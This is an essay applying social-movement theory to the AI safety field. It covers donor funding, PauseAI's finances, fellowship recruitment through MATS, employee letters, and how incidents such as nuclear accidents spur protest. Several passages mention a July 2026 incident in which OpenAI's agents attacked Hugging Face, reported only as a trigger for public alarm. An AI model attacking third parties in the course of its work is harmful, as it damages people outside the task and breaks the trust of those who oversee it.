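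Far more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and that it covers giving to every cause. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had listed its shares by late November. Chen asked grant-makers how they would manage if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted relayed an AI system's estimate that this had a 10% chance of happening, and thought the real chance was, if anything, higher. Chen suspects that two of the main donors, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are heavily invested in AI.

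McCarthy and Zald expected society's spare wealth to fund movements. For AI safety, that wealth comes from the industry the movement wants to restrain, a case they did not consider. A crash in that industry would cut the movement's income, but it would also leave AI companies with less money to build dangerous systems, so the loss might matter less than it seems. Money has also moved into elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that campaign committees favouring AI safety had become major funders in the American midterms, where they faced well-funded opponents.

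### PauseAI's appeal for money

PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 funding appeal by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, with groups in more than 15 countries. Redwood's grant alone was 60 times that amount. The appeal said that PauseAI's money would run out in October. PauseAI would need $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and about $1 million to carry out its plans, including hiring a fundraiser so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million, it could run paid campaigns and put lobbyists in several capitals.

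Da Rui and Fournes make a nearly pure resource mobilization argument. They write that PauseAI is short of money rather than supporters, and that around 200 people apply to volunteer every month, more than it can absorb. They also argue that a movement has to be organised before a crisis, because the political opening that follows will not last long enough to build one. They are asking for money, so they have an incentive to say this, and some readers had other explanations. One pointed out that a statement against superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people did not want to associate with the group. PauseAI replied that its problem was reach rather than reputation, since the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. Another reader liked the strategy but had not donated, because PauseAI's international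 body does not work in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced systems.

The same discussion showed the competition McCarthy and Zald described. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. When a prospective donor mentioned it under PauseAI's appeal, PauseAI US's development director offered to talk to him about a gift, and another reader was sarcastic about the poaching. McCarthy and Zald also predicted tension in organisations whose local chapters combine conscience constituents with people who have their own grievances. A founder of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI, and said that volunteers work to keep the message to politicians on extinction. The international body licenses its name to the chapters and can withdraw the licence.

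PauseAI survived its October deadline. While readers were still discussing its appeal, it reported a donation that would last about two more months, which moved the deadline to December. It said that if the money did run out, it would return to relying on volunteers. The British group kept organising, and *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) advertised the group's London march for 21 November. The British group's activity is weak evidence about the international body's finances, because national chapters can survive without that body. The Australian chapter does not rely on the international body's money, and the French one has over 100 paying members and staff on its own payroll.

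Other grassroots groups were short of money too. Gates (2026), who founded a campaigning group, wrote on 25 November in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that they had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates added that organisations short of money pass up opportunities, and that new funds would help if they came within weeks.

The Hugging Face attack came soon after PauseAI's appeal and provided a rough test of its argument. Alarm about AI rose sharply, but London's November march drew hundreds of people, as February's had. Either a group with almost no money could not turn alarm into turnout, or most alarmed people do not want to march. A similar attempt by a well-funded group would help to decide between these explanations, but there hasn't been one.

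### Did donors manufacture the concern?

In November 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He cited the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has listed hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors close to effective altruism, namely Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She puts the total at over $1 billion.

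Weiss-Blatt explained the total in a post on X, which is preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks. She started from two summaries of spending, of $500 million and $883 million, and added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which both had omitted. That gives about $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion. But the institute received the $665 million, nearly all of it in a gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021, and at a spending rate of $17 million a year it can hardly have spent most of it. The gift is part of the movement's wealth, but most of it should not be counted as spending on persuasion.

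Weiss-Blatt's argument differs from the one Sacks took from her work. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she contends that the leaders of effective altruism cared most about extinction from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits and donations. Her evidence is mostly their own words. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that the movement's careers group always talked about "lives saved". An influential member replied that this was the right public face, and that committed members could hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered only because they eventually brought people into "the actual plot". The Centre for Effective Altruism later depicted its outreach as a funnel, and wrote that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone one stage along.

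The quotations show that some leaders thought it wise to keep quiet about AI in public. But several come from members complaining about the practice, and a 2019 guide told organisers to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. Weiss-Blatt's evidence also counts against Sacks's version of events, because Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016. If effective altruists were already playing down their worry about AI in 2011, a grant programme that began five years later did not create that worry.

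It gives better support to a narrower claim, that organisers used supporters and goodwill won for one cause to build another. This practice fits McCarthy and Zald's theory. But William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote in 2012 that newcomers concerned about poverty often heard the arguments about existential risk and came to accept them. Outreach exposed people to the arguments, but they still had to find them convincing.

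The work done before the large grants is also hard to explain as a product of donors. Campos and Schiff describe a field that began with modest gifts from a few private donors, and the tally records almost no money before 2014. By then the two founding institutes had been working for nearly a decade, and Bostrom was about to publish *Superintelligence*. Both institutes had some funding, since Thiel was supporting Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's belonged to an Oxford school that the computer entrepreneur James Martin had paid for. This is good evidence for the weak claim and suggests that modest amounts were enough to develop the ideas.

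The large donors say the arguments persuaded them to support the cause. Tallinn has said that he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and asked to meet him. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, five months before his gift. People tend to describe their own motives kindly, but Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is better documented than most. In 2012, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it to donors. In 2016, by then in charge of Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had changed his mind. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, but after talking to some of them he concluded that no field had properly examined the question. Karnofsky, who would go on to direct most of the field's money, had therefore turned the cause down for years when he could have supported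 it, which is hard to explain if money came first.

Karnofsky changed his mind among friends and colleagues who already took the risk seriously, and Tallinn had the time and money to follow up an essay he liked. These donors were probably easier to persuade than most people, which is one reason to expect an idea to find rich supporters in the social circle it came from.

### Did grants come before research?

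The 2026 tally is an attempt to trace the field's genealogy by comparing when money and research reached each of its branches. It covers 129 organisations and people and 18 lines of research from 2005 to June 2026. Each entry has a date, an amount where there is one, a source and the compiler's level of confidence. The compiler measured research activity by counting preprints that matched sets of keywords, and made a separate count for the whole field that included each paper only once.

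The compiler concluded that funding and research were systematically mismatched. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, had about 37 times as much research as its grants would predict. In governance, funding outpaced publications, as yearly grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The interpretability figure is based on only about $1 million of grants, because the tally leaves out what Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own researchers, who do much of the interpretability research. It also counts investment in start-ups separately, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Another $83.6 million of grants is not assigned to any single safety research area. The paper counts depend heavily on the search terms, and the total fell severalfold when the compiler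 stopped counting every paper that contained the word "interpretability". Governance researchers often write briefs for officials, which a count of preprints misses. The compiler calls the causal explanations interpretation, and warns that the number of events recorded for a year reflects how thoroughly somebody searched that year.

The count for the whole field, which is more trustworthy, rose from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Open Philanthropy reports that its spending on technical safety fell from its 2021 peak to about $50 million in 2024. This contradicts a simple version of the money claim, in which papers follow the main donor's grants. The 2021 grants may have trained people who published three or four years later, or companies and governments may have taken over the funding. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply opposite views of how much the donor mattered. ChatGPT's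 release, which made the subject fashionable in the middle of the period, explains the growth at least as well.

One pattern does match McCarthy and Zald, who expected newcomers to a crowded industry to specialise. The tally lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and most had one to five people and a narrow speciality. However, the compiler searched recent years more closely than earlier ones and may have missed small groups that opened and closed in the 2010s.

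### What donors chose to fund

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined claims that wealthy patrons had started the American civil rights movement or had set out to tame it. They found that patrons did not start the movement, because most foundation money followed the protests, and that the money went mainly to moderate groups and to organisations run by professionals. They called this channelling. Groups that write good proposals, keep proper accounts and don't embarrass a foundation's board get grants and grow, while the others struggle. Over time the movement comes to resemble the groups that get funded, without any patron having to order anyone to be moderate. American tax law also encourages moderation, because private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying and charities may do only a limited amount of it.

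Donors' funding choices in AI safety fit this account well. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and $5.6 million to Russell's centre at Berkeley. It also paid for training programmes and policy fellowships. PauseAI, the best-known protest group, had to run several national campaigns on less money than a small research team costs.

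The thesis is hard to apply to the years before 2023 because there was no protest to channel. Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first demonstration, in May 2023. Donors had been paying researchers because the field consisted of researchers and philosophers, and because they thought research would work. Channelling becomes a fair description only after the release of ChatGPT, when people were willing to protest and the large grants kept going elsewhere. Even then, MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, is one exception. In 2024 it turned from technical research to public communication and policy, and its leaders now argue for halting the race to superintelligence, which is the opposite of what donors would have wanted if they were quietly pushing the field towards respectability.

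The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI over three years from 2017 was the most direct attempt to steer a recipient. The foundation wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties give reason to doubt that the foundation could judge OpenAI impartially.

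Any influence that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant bought did not last. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a much larger sum, $1 billion, from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year and voted with the majority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. A patron has power over a recipient when the recipient has few other sources of money, as was true of the organisations Jenkins and Eckert studied. OpenAI found richer backers, but small non-profits usually can't, so channelling should work best on the parts of AI safety with the least power over how AI is built.

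### How the theory changes the dispute

In McCarthy and Zald's terms, ideas and money explain different parts of the movement's rise. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments explain why some people, a few of them very rich, came to think that advanced AI could end in disaster, while grants explain which of those people could leave their jobs to work on the problem, and in what kind of organisation. The arguments persuaded the large donors before they gave money.

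This gives the critics a better argument than the one Sacks made. From 2016, funding from a small number of donors allowed people worried about extinction to make a living as researchers or policy analysts, but seldom as protest organisers. The arguments about extinction cannot explain that difference, since the researchers and organisers had often read the same books. The donors might answer that they backed whatever seemed most likely to work, but that judgement was also an idea, and nobody could test it at the time.

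If people who have recently grown rich from AI fund grassroots groups, the size of the protests may show whether lack of money was holding them back, as PauseAI says. Growth from hundreds of protesters to many thousands would support PauseAI's view, while crowds that stayed small would support the donors who preferred research and doubted that many people would march.

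## Who joins and what it costs them

Whether richer protest groups would draw bigger crowds depends partly on who is free to march and what they would risk or give up by marching. The best-known study of this question, the sociologist Doug McAdam's book *Freedom Summer*, concerns a much more dangerous campaign. In the summer of 1964, more than 1,000 volunteers, mostly white students from privileged northern families, went to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in improvised schools. Within ten days segregationists had murdered three participants, and dozens more suffered beatings and arrests, according to a Publishers Weekly review of the book.

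### The applicants who stayed at home

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam used application forms from the Freedom Summer project in Mississippi to compare 720 volunteers who went with 241 who withdrew. Both groups had cared enough to apply, so sympathy for the cause could not explain much of the difference. The volunteers who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. McAdam concluded that strong agreement with a movement's values inclines people to take part, while past activism and friends in the movement lead them to act on it.

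McAdam also distinguished between the cost and the risk of activism. Cost is the time, money and energy that an activity takes, and risk is the legal, social or physical danger that people expect from it. His example was signing a petition, which takes a moment but could ruin a career at the height of McCarthyism, the American hunt for communists in the early 1950s.

A person with few commitments should find the costs and risks of activism easier to bear. McAdam called this freedom "biographical availability", meaning the absence of constraints such as a full-time job, marriage or children. But his own data on applicants to Freedom Summer did not show the expected effect. Beyerlein and Hipp (2006), in *A two-stage model for a two-stage process*, note that married applicants and those with full-time jobs were more likely to go to Mississippi, and that applicants over 22 were more likely to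 go than those aged 18 to 21. The later tests they collected gave the idea no more support.

| Campaign | People compared | Effect of personal constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Summer | Applicants | Married people and full-time workers were more likely to go |
| Sanctuary, part of the American peace movement on Central America | Members | Marriage made no difference; people with children at home did more risky work; older members did less of the costly work |
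| Harvest brigades in Nicaragua | Applicants | People with the least flexible jobs were more likely to go; the youngest and oldest dropped out more |
| A local fight against a hazardous-waste site | Members | Marriage, children and full-time work made no difference |
| Bread for the World, an anti-hunger group | Members | Marriage, children and age made no difference |
| Bern Declaration, a Swiss solidarity group | Members | People who spent more time in paid work were more involved; age made no difference |

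The Nicaraguan harvest study, Nepstad and Smith's *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (1999), confirmed that personal ties matter. It also argued that McAdam's model gave too little weight to people's ability to get around obstacles. For example, a parent who badly wants to go can find someone to look after the children.

Beyerlein and Hipp had a different explanation. These studies all sampled people who had already joined a group or applied to a project, so anyone whose job or family had put them off was missing. To include those people, Beyerlein and Hipp used a 1996 survey that asked 1,332 American adults whether they would march against a government action they strongly opposed, and whether they had marched or demonstrated against the government in the past five years. Married people were about 40% less willing than single people, and students were more willing than people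 in nearly every other situation. After accounting for willingness, they found that neither marriage nor work made any further difference to who had marched.

Beyerlein and Hipp's results do not support every part of the theory. Willingness to march peaked at about age 44, although the theory predicts that the young and the retired should be most willing, and people with more children aged 6 to 12 were slightly more willing. The study also compared people's present willingness with their past marches, so marching may have made some respondents more willing. When Beyerlein and Hipp reran the analysis assuming that willingness and marching influenced each other equally, the effects of marriage and work remained. Only 23% of those who said they definitely would march had done so.

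Together, the studies suggest that jobs and families affect who considers activism, while friends and past activism have more to do with who follows through.

### The path into AI safety work

Most people who come to work in AI safety do so through a series of small steps. They might join a student group or an online course, get career advice, and then win a fellowship that leads to a job. The early steps take a few evenings and carry almost no risk. They also attract people who already want to work in the field. According to *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights*, the vast majority of respondents who took one introductory course planned to look next for a job, an internship or a fellowship. By contrast, Freedom Summer volunteers paid their own way and expected to go back to college in the autumn.

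Career advisers and employers keep sending people to the same few programmes. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. Several of the 38 leaders who answered named the same courses and fellowships when asked how newcomers should build their skills.

Getting a fellowship is the hardest step. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer intake, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out the weakest applicants and helped to score the rest, and mentors ranked the roughly 600 who reached the final stage. About a quarter of the applicants, 569 people, had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, an applicant to the next intake estimated that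 the first form, which asks for a CV, two essays and the names of referees, takes one to three hours. Most of the effort goes into months of preparation. MATS advises applicants to build visible evidence of their skills, gain research experience and make connections in the AI safety community, and says the programme is for people committed to the cause, "not merely a general career in AI".

That advice closely matches McAdam's finding that volunteers had more earlier involvement and more ties to other participants than no-shows did. In Mississippi, this background helped people keep a promise they had already made, whereas in AI safety it helps selectors choose among people who all want to come. A late start or a lack of contacts is therefore a bigger obstacle than it would be for a protest.

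The fellows' backgrounds are less certain, because the surveys reach people who finished the programme and stayed in touch. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers people who finished before the winter of 2023–24. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a doctorate for 20%. About half were working on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Most were near the start of their careers, but some people enter the field later. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team before he took two AI safety courses and changed careers in 2025.

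In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies, probably from the more successful and engaged. MATS wrote in its summary that 50 to 80% or more of them worked for AI safety organisations, but its table implies about 95%, so neither figure is dependable. Their answers about what they had gained are more useful. Improved skills had 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional contacts 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. These alumni value the credentials and contacts that help them get hired as well as the skills.

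*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 people had taken part over four years and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If that is right, alumni of this one programme would make up about a third of the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount of the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and also found about 80% still in the field, but had no formal definition of working in AI safety. More than a tenth had done a second fellowship, which suggests that there are more paid training posts than jobs to follow them, or that some people value the posts for their own sake.

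### A fellow, an employee and a protester

A graduate who won a place for the summer of 2026 got twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, travel and $12,000 to spend on computing. The stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, a decent wage for someone just out of university who would like to do the work anyway. It is a large sacrifice for an engineer who could join an AI company instead, since even in 2018 specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000. Free housing in Berkeley also does little for parents whose children go to school in another city.

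The programme therefore removes some of the constraints McAdam had in mind. A full-time job normally leaves less time for activism, but for fellows the two are the same. Constraints remain for people who can't move or would have to take a large pay cut. According to *Applying to MATS*, about three-quarters of fellows stay on for an extension and about half come from abroad, so fellows are often willing to move far for an uncertain career.

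Employees of AI companies can write a public criticism in an afternoon, but they risk losing their jobs for it. Much of their wealth is in company shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked even his vested shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By his own account, those shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. An employee can resign from a company only once, although Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 had a far larger audience than Kokotajlo's.

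After a stock market listing such as Anthropic's, employees whose shares have vested can afford to leave once they are allowed to sell, while newer colleagues can see exactly how much they would lose by leaving. If money is what keeps people quiet, one would expect more public criticism from long-serving staff in 2027. Their silence would suggest either that they agree with the company or that they think they can do more from inside.

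Protesters make the most obvious sacrifices. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three members of Stop AI, a civil disobedience group, in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, was among three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices that September. A criminal record could bar someone from the government posts that policy fellows want, and a hunger strike is nearly impossible for anyone with a job or small children. Nobody pays people to take these risks, so biographical availability probably matters more for protesters than for others in the field.

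Few people begin with a protest as risky as a hunger strike. For *Scientists as activists*, Finnerty (2026) spent two years with scientists who had joined the climate group Extinction Rebellion in Britain. They became more willing to take risks as they gained experience, though worries about work, family and ethics still affected each decision. They first took part alongside other scientists, which made protest seem like something a scientist might do. AI researchers who march could follow the same course, but the London marches are recent. So far, the effort and risk involved have been much closer to those of signing a petition than to those of Freedom Summer.

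### When dissent is cheap

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The 2025 headcount found as many people in the entire AI safety field, including non-profits and think tanks, so most of the signatories probably did not work on AI safety. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks, and several withheld their names.

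Signing a letter takes the same effort whether 13 or 1,100 people do it, but the risk is much smaller in a crowd. A company can easily push out one critic, while dismissing hundreds of engineers would damage the business and confirm the critics' complaint. An employee also runs little risk by asking for something the chief executive is about to endorse, and by September the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for slower development. The timing helped too, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month.

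Signing the letter carried little risk, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly any one person felt. Kokotajlo's refusal is much stronger evidence of his own conviction. But low-risk dissent draws in people with mortgages and children, who would never resign in protest, and it lets them see how many colleagues agree. That has some importance because McAdam found that ties to other participants helped turn sympathisers into volunteers.

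Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI workers could get results because companies found them so hard to replace. He built on a remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that researchers could "vote with their feet" because they were scarce. Using a set of conditions from labour economics, Belfield reasoned that AI companies needed highly skilled staff, could not keep going with a skeleton crew, and had products that needed constant maintenance. Those that sold to the public had reputations to protect. Some AI workers also seemed ready to leave on principle. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

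His best example was Google, where about 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, an American military AI project. Within two months, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The same year, 20,000 staff and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped end a rule that forced full-time employees to settle such complaints in private arbitration.

Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left. Universities were training more specialists, which might eventually make each worker easier to replace. He thought newcomers might be less united than researchers who had spent years meeting at the same small conferences.

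Parts of Belfield's argument about AI researchers' bargaining power look weaker in 2026. Thousands of people now compete for a hundred or so places on one safety fellowship, so junior safety researchers can hardly threaten to withhold their labour. Companies may also come to depend less on their staff as their AI systems learn to write code and run experiments, a possibility Belfield did not consider. Researchers who automate research could therefore weaken their own position. A few senior researchers probably still have bargaining power because they know things that no new recruit could quickly learn.

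The 2026 letter does not settle whether employees have bargaining power over AI companies. The Project Maven campaign showed such power because Google gave up something it wanted. When AI companies' leaders began to call for a slower pace in September, they had also seen the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the public's reaction to both, any of which may have influenced them. A better test would be a demand that the companies don't want to meet, made when nothing has recently gone wrong.

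### Free to join, but why would they?

Biographical availability doesn't explain why anyone would care whether AI is dangerous. A student with no job, no children and plenty of friends in AI safety might still not take the subject seriously. McAdam's comparison doesn't explain this either, because he studied people who already agreed with the cause, and his model starts from that agreement. Eddy (2010), in *Freedom summer abroad*, looked for an explanation among volunteers who did human rights work in conflict zones. Eddy found four distinct routes into this work, including pacifist churches and anarchist politics, and thought earlier research had underrated changes of attitude and life-changing events.

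The objection is right, and the history of AI safety strengthens it. Students in 2005 had about as much free time as students in 2025, yet almost none of them worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Free time can therefore help explain why the field has so many young people, but not why it grew. Three other changes may have contributed to that growth. The arguments reached more people, developments in AI gave them more reason to listen, and organisations began to pay them to do the work.

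In *The Mobilization of Paid and Volunteer Activists in the Neighborhood Movement* (1983), Pamela Oliver asked whether paid activists are ordinary activists who happen to have a salary or a different sort of person whom the salary attracts. If pay makes up for weak conviction, paid staff should be less committed than volunteers. She surveyed both at the 1979 convention of an American association of neighbourhood groups, many of which relied on money from governments, foundations and churches. The paid activists were just as well integrated politically and socially as the volunteers, and they held more left-wing views and had longer histories of activism than the volunteers did. Oliver concluded that the most committed people take the paid posts when there is money for them.

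Her sample had serious limits, as she acknowledged, and a single survey can't show whether conviction came before the salary, since work can deepen belief. McAdam's book on Freedom Summer argued that the experience radicalised the volunteers, according to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*. He found the reverse when he studied Teach For America, which places recent graduates as paid teachers in poor districts. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America* reports that people who finished the two years were less active in civic life afterwards than either those who had dropped out or those who had turned down a place.

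Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI safety, though it would not be hard to do, since MATS knows who declined its offers and who narrowly missed one. If most of those people now work in the field anyway, the fellowship mainly helped to train people who would have joined regardless. If they took ordinary software jobs instead, the paid places brought in people who would not otherwise have joined. The 569 people who applied again after an earlier attempt kept trying without pay, which weakly suggests commitment, though they may also have wanted a good CV. At least two alumni have helped train new models at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and a safety fellowship is a reasonable way into that job.

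Paid posts have probably changed who joins. They have let in people who could not have worked for free, and have favoured those with research skills, the right contacts and the freedom to move over those who mainly offer a willingness to protest in the street. They are much less likely to have created the belief that AI is dangerous, since the fellowships turn away so many people who already hold it. But as salaries and prestige grow, joining becomes weaker evidence of what a person believes. Someone who joined in 2005 gave up an ordinary career for a cause that most academics thought absurd, which is far better evidence that the arguments persuaded people than an application for a paid place in 2026.

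## Capability jumps and incidents as triggers for joining

Free time and paid jobs help explain who can act on a belief that AI is dangerous, but not when they act. A dramatic event is a likely trigger. Sociologists have studied such triggers largely through accidents at nuclear power stations, and they disagree about whether an accident creates protest or only sets off protest that activists had already prepared.

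### Grievances that arrive overnight

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. In 1981 the sociologist Edward Walsh showed that anti-nuclear activity in the area had risen strongly after the accident. This was a problem for McCarthy and Zald, who thought discontent was too common to explain why movements rise and fall. Walsh's work suggested that some discontent is new, created by a "suddenly imposed grievance", a dramatic and unexpected event that draws people into action. Koopmans and Duyvendak note in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that he also recognised the importance of earlier activism around Harrisburg. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes his remark that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available".

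James Jasper and Jane Poulsen studied a related idea, the moral shock, in 1995. *Emotions and Social Movements* (Goodwin and Jasper 2006) defines it as an unexpected event or piece of information that outrages people so much that they become inclined towards political action, whether or not they know anyone in the movement. One of its examples is *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion nationwide, which angered some Catholic housewives into years of activism.

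A suddenly imposed grievance happens to a group of people, whereas a moral shock is one person's reaction. Everyone living near Three Mile Island acquired a grievance, whether the accident made them angry or frightened. A photograph of an animal experiment can outrage someone who has no personal stake, even if the practice is decades old. Goodwin and Jasper add that sudden changes can arouse both dread, which can paralyse people, and anger, which can mobilise them. Activists therefore try to create anger and suggest a target for it. This is a problem for AI safety, because the prospect of human extinction seems more likely to produce dread than anger.

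Jasper and Poulsen compared how people joined animal rights and anti-nuclear protests. Animal rights protesters gave more weight to things they had read or seen, while anti-nuclear protesters gave more weight to friends, family and previous activism. They concluded that shocks can recruit strangers where a movement has few networks to draw on. Animal rights organisers had pictures that anybody could understand at once, while anti-nuclear organisers could call on people who had already campaigned for other causes.

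After a single accident, some people can be drawn into protest by a shared grievance and others through existing social networks. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland 1988) compared four protest groups that formed after the accident at Three Mile Island. In two communities, people mostly joined because of a shared grievance, and existing networks mattered less. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited through friends. The groups still differed in their networks and ideology two years later.

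### One accident in four countries

The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 tested Walsh's idea more strictly, because many countries faced the same problem at the same time. If a sudden grievance were enough, protest should have risen similarly in all of them. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, using one national newspaper per country. West Germany had a surge of mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. France had slightly more protests than before but no significant rise in the number of protesters, and Dutch protest did not change.

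The German movement was already campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, and had brought out 80,000 people less than a month before the explosion. The Social Democrats, a major party, also opposed the plant. The Dutch movement had largely fallen apart after losing a campaign in 1981. Its remaining target was a plan for new nuclear power stations, but the government, facing an election, quickly postponed the decision. Only a few dozen people came to the Dutch rallies.

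The comparison is imperfect because the countries with more fallout also had more protest. By the yearly averages that Koopmans and Duyvendak cite, West Germany and Switzerland received more radiation than France and the Netherlands. They argue that nobody could have known this in the first weeks, when contamination varied from place to place and people depended on officials and journalists to learn of it. Their argument is reasonable, but protest counts from Austria or Finland, which had some of the highest averages, would have strengthened it.

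People in AI safety were drawing lessons from these accidents before ChatGPT existed. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a Stanford summer fellowship, considers how the public might respond to a "warning shot", an AI accident that does visible damage but falls short of catastrophe. Before Three Mile Island, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear power plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were both about 45%. The essay attributes much of the reaction to circumstances. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and there was little other news that week. Earlier American nuclear accidents, some of them fatal, had attracted far less attention.

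The essay advised influencing media coverage before an AI accident, finding allies and preparing workable policies. The author called a single case weak evidence. Although this was one student's essay and not a campaign plan, it shows that people in the field were thinking about how to use an incident years before one occurred.

### What would make an AI event a shock

An AI release or incident can work as a shock only if people notice it, see it as a threat, blame someone for it, and have some way to act. Blame turns fear into anger, but without a way to act, the anger has no effect. People may be quick to blame. Goodwin and Jasper describe experiments by the sociologist William Gamson and his colleagues in which ordinary people exposed to abuses by authority figures became hostile to the authority before they had a worked-out account of the injustice. People who already distrust technology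 companies may need little help deciding whom to blame for an AI accident.

| Event | Noticed | Read as a threat | Someone to blame | A way to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Very widely | By some | No | Very little |
| GPT-4 and the pause letter, March 2023 | Widely | By the signatories | AI companies in general | Signing |
| Hinton's resignation, May 2023 | Widely | Yes | No | No |
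| Grok's fake images, early 2026 | Worldwide | Yes, with identifiable victims | The company behind Grok | Pressure on regulators and app stores |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Widely, especially by insiders and officials | Yes | OpenAI | Good for insiders, poor for the public |

ChatGPT easily meets the first condition, since it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release. Most of them were trying out a useful or amusing product, which is unlikely to provoke outrage. Some people did grow uneasy. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, just after the release, and 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT may not explain the whole rise, because the same months included GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. The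 question also covered every kind of worry about AI, including jobs and privacy.

GPT-4, which was much more capable than earlier models, came out on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter described GPT-4 as a step in a dangerous race, held the companies responsible and gave readers something to do, none of which the release did by itself. The institute already had money and had worked on AI risk for years. Without such a group, some researchers would surely still have voiced alarm, but it is hard to see who could have gathered their signatures in a week.

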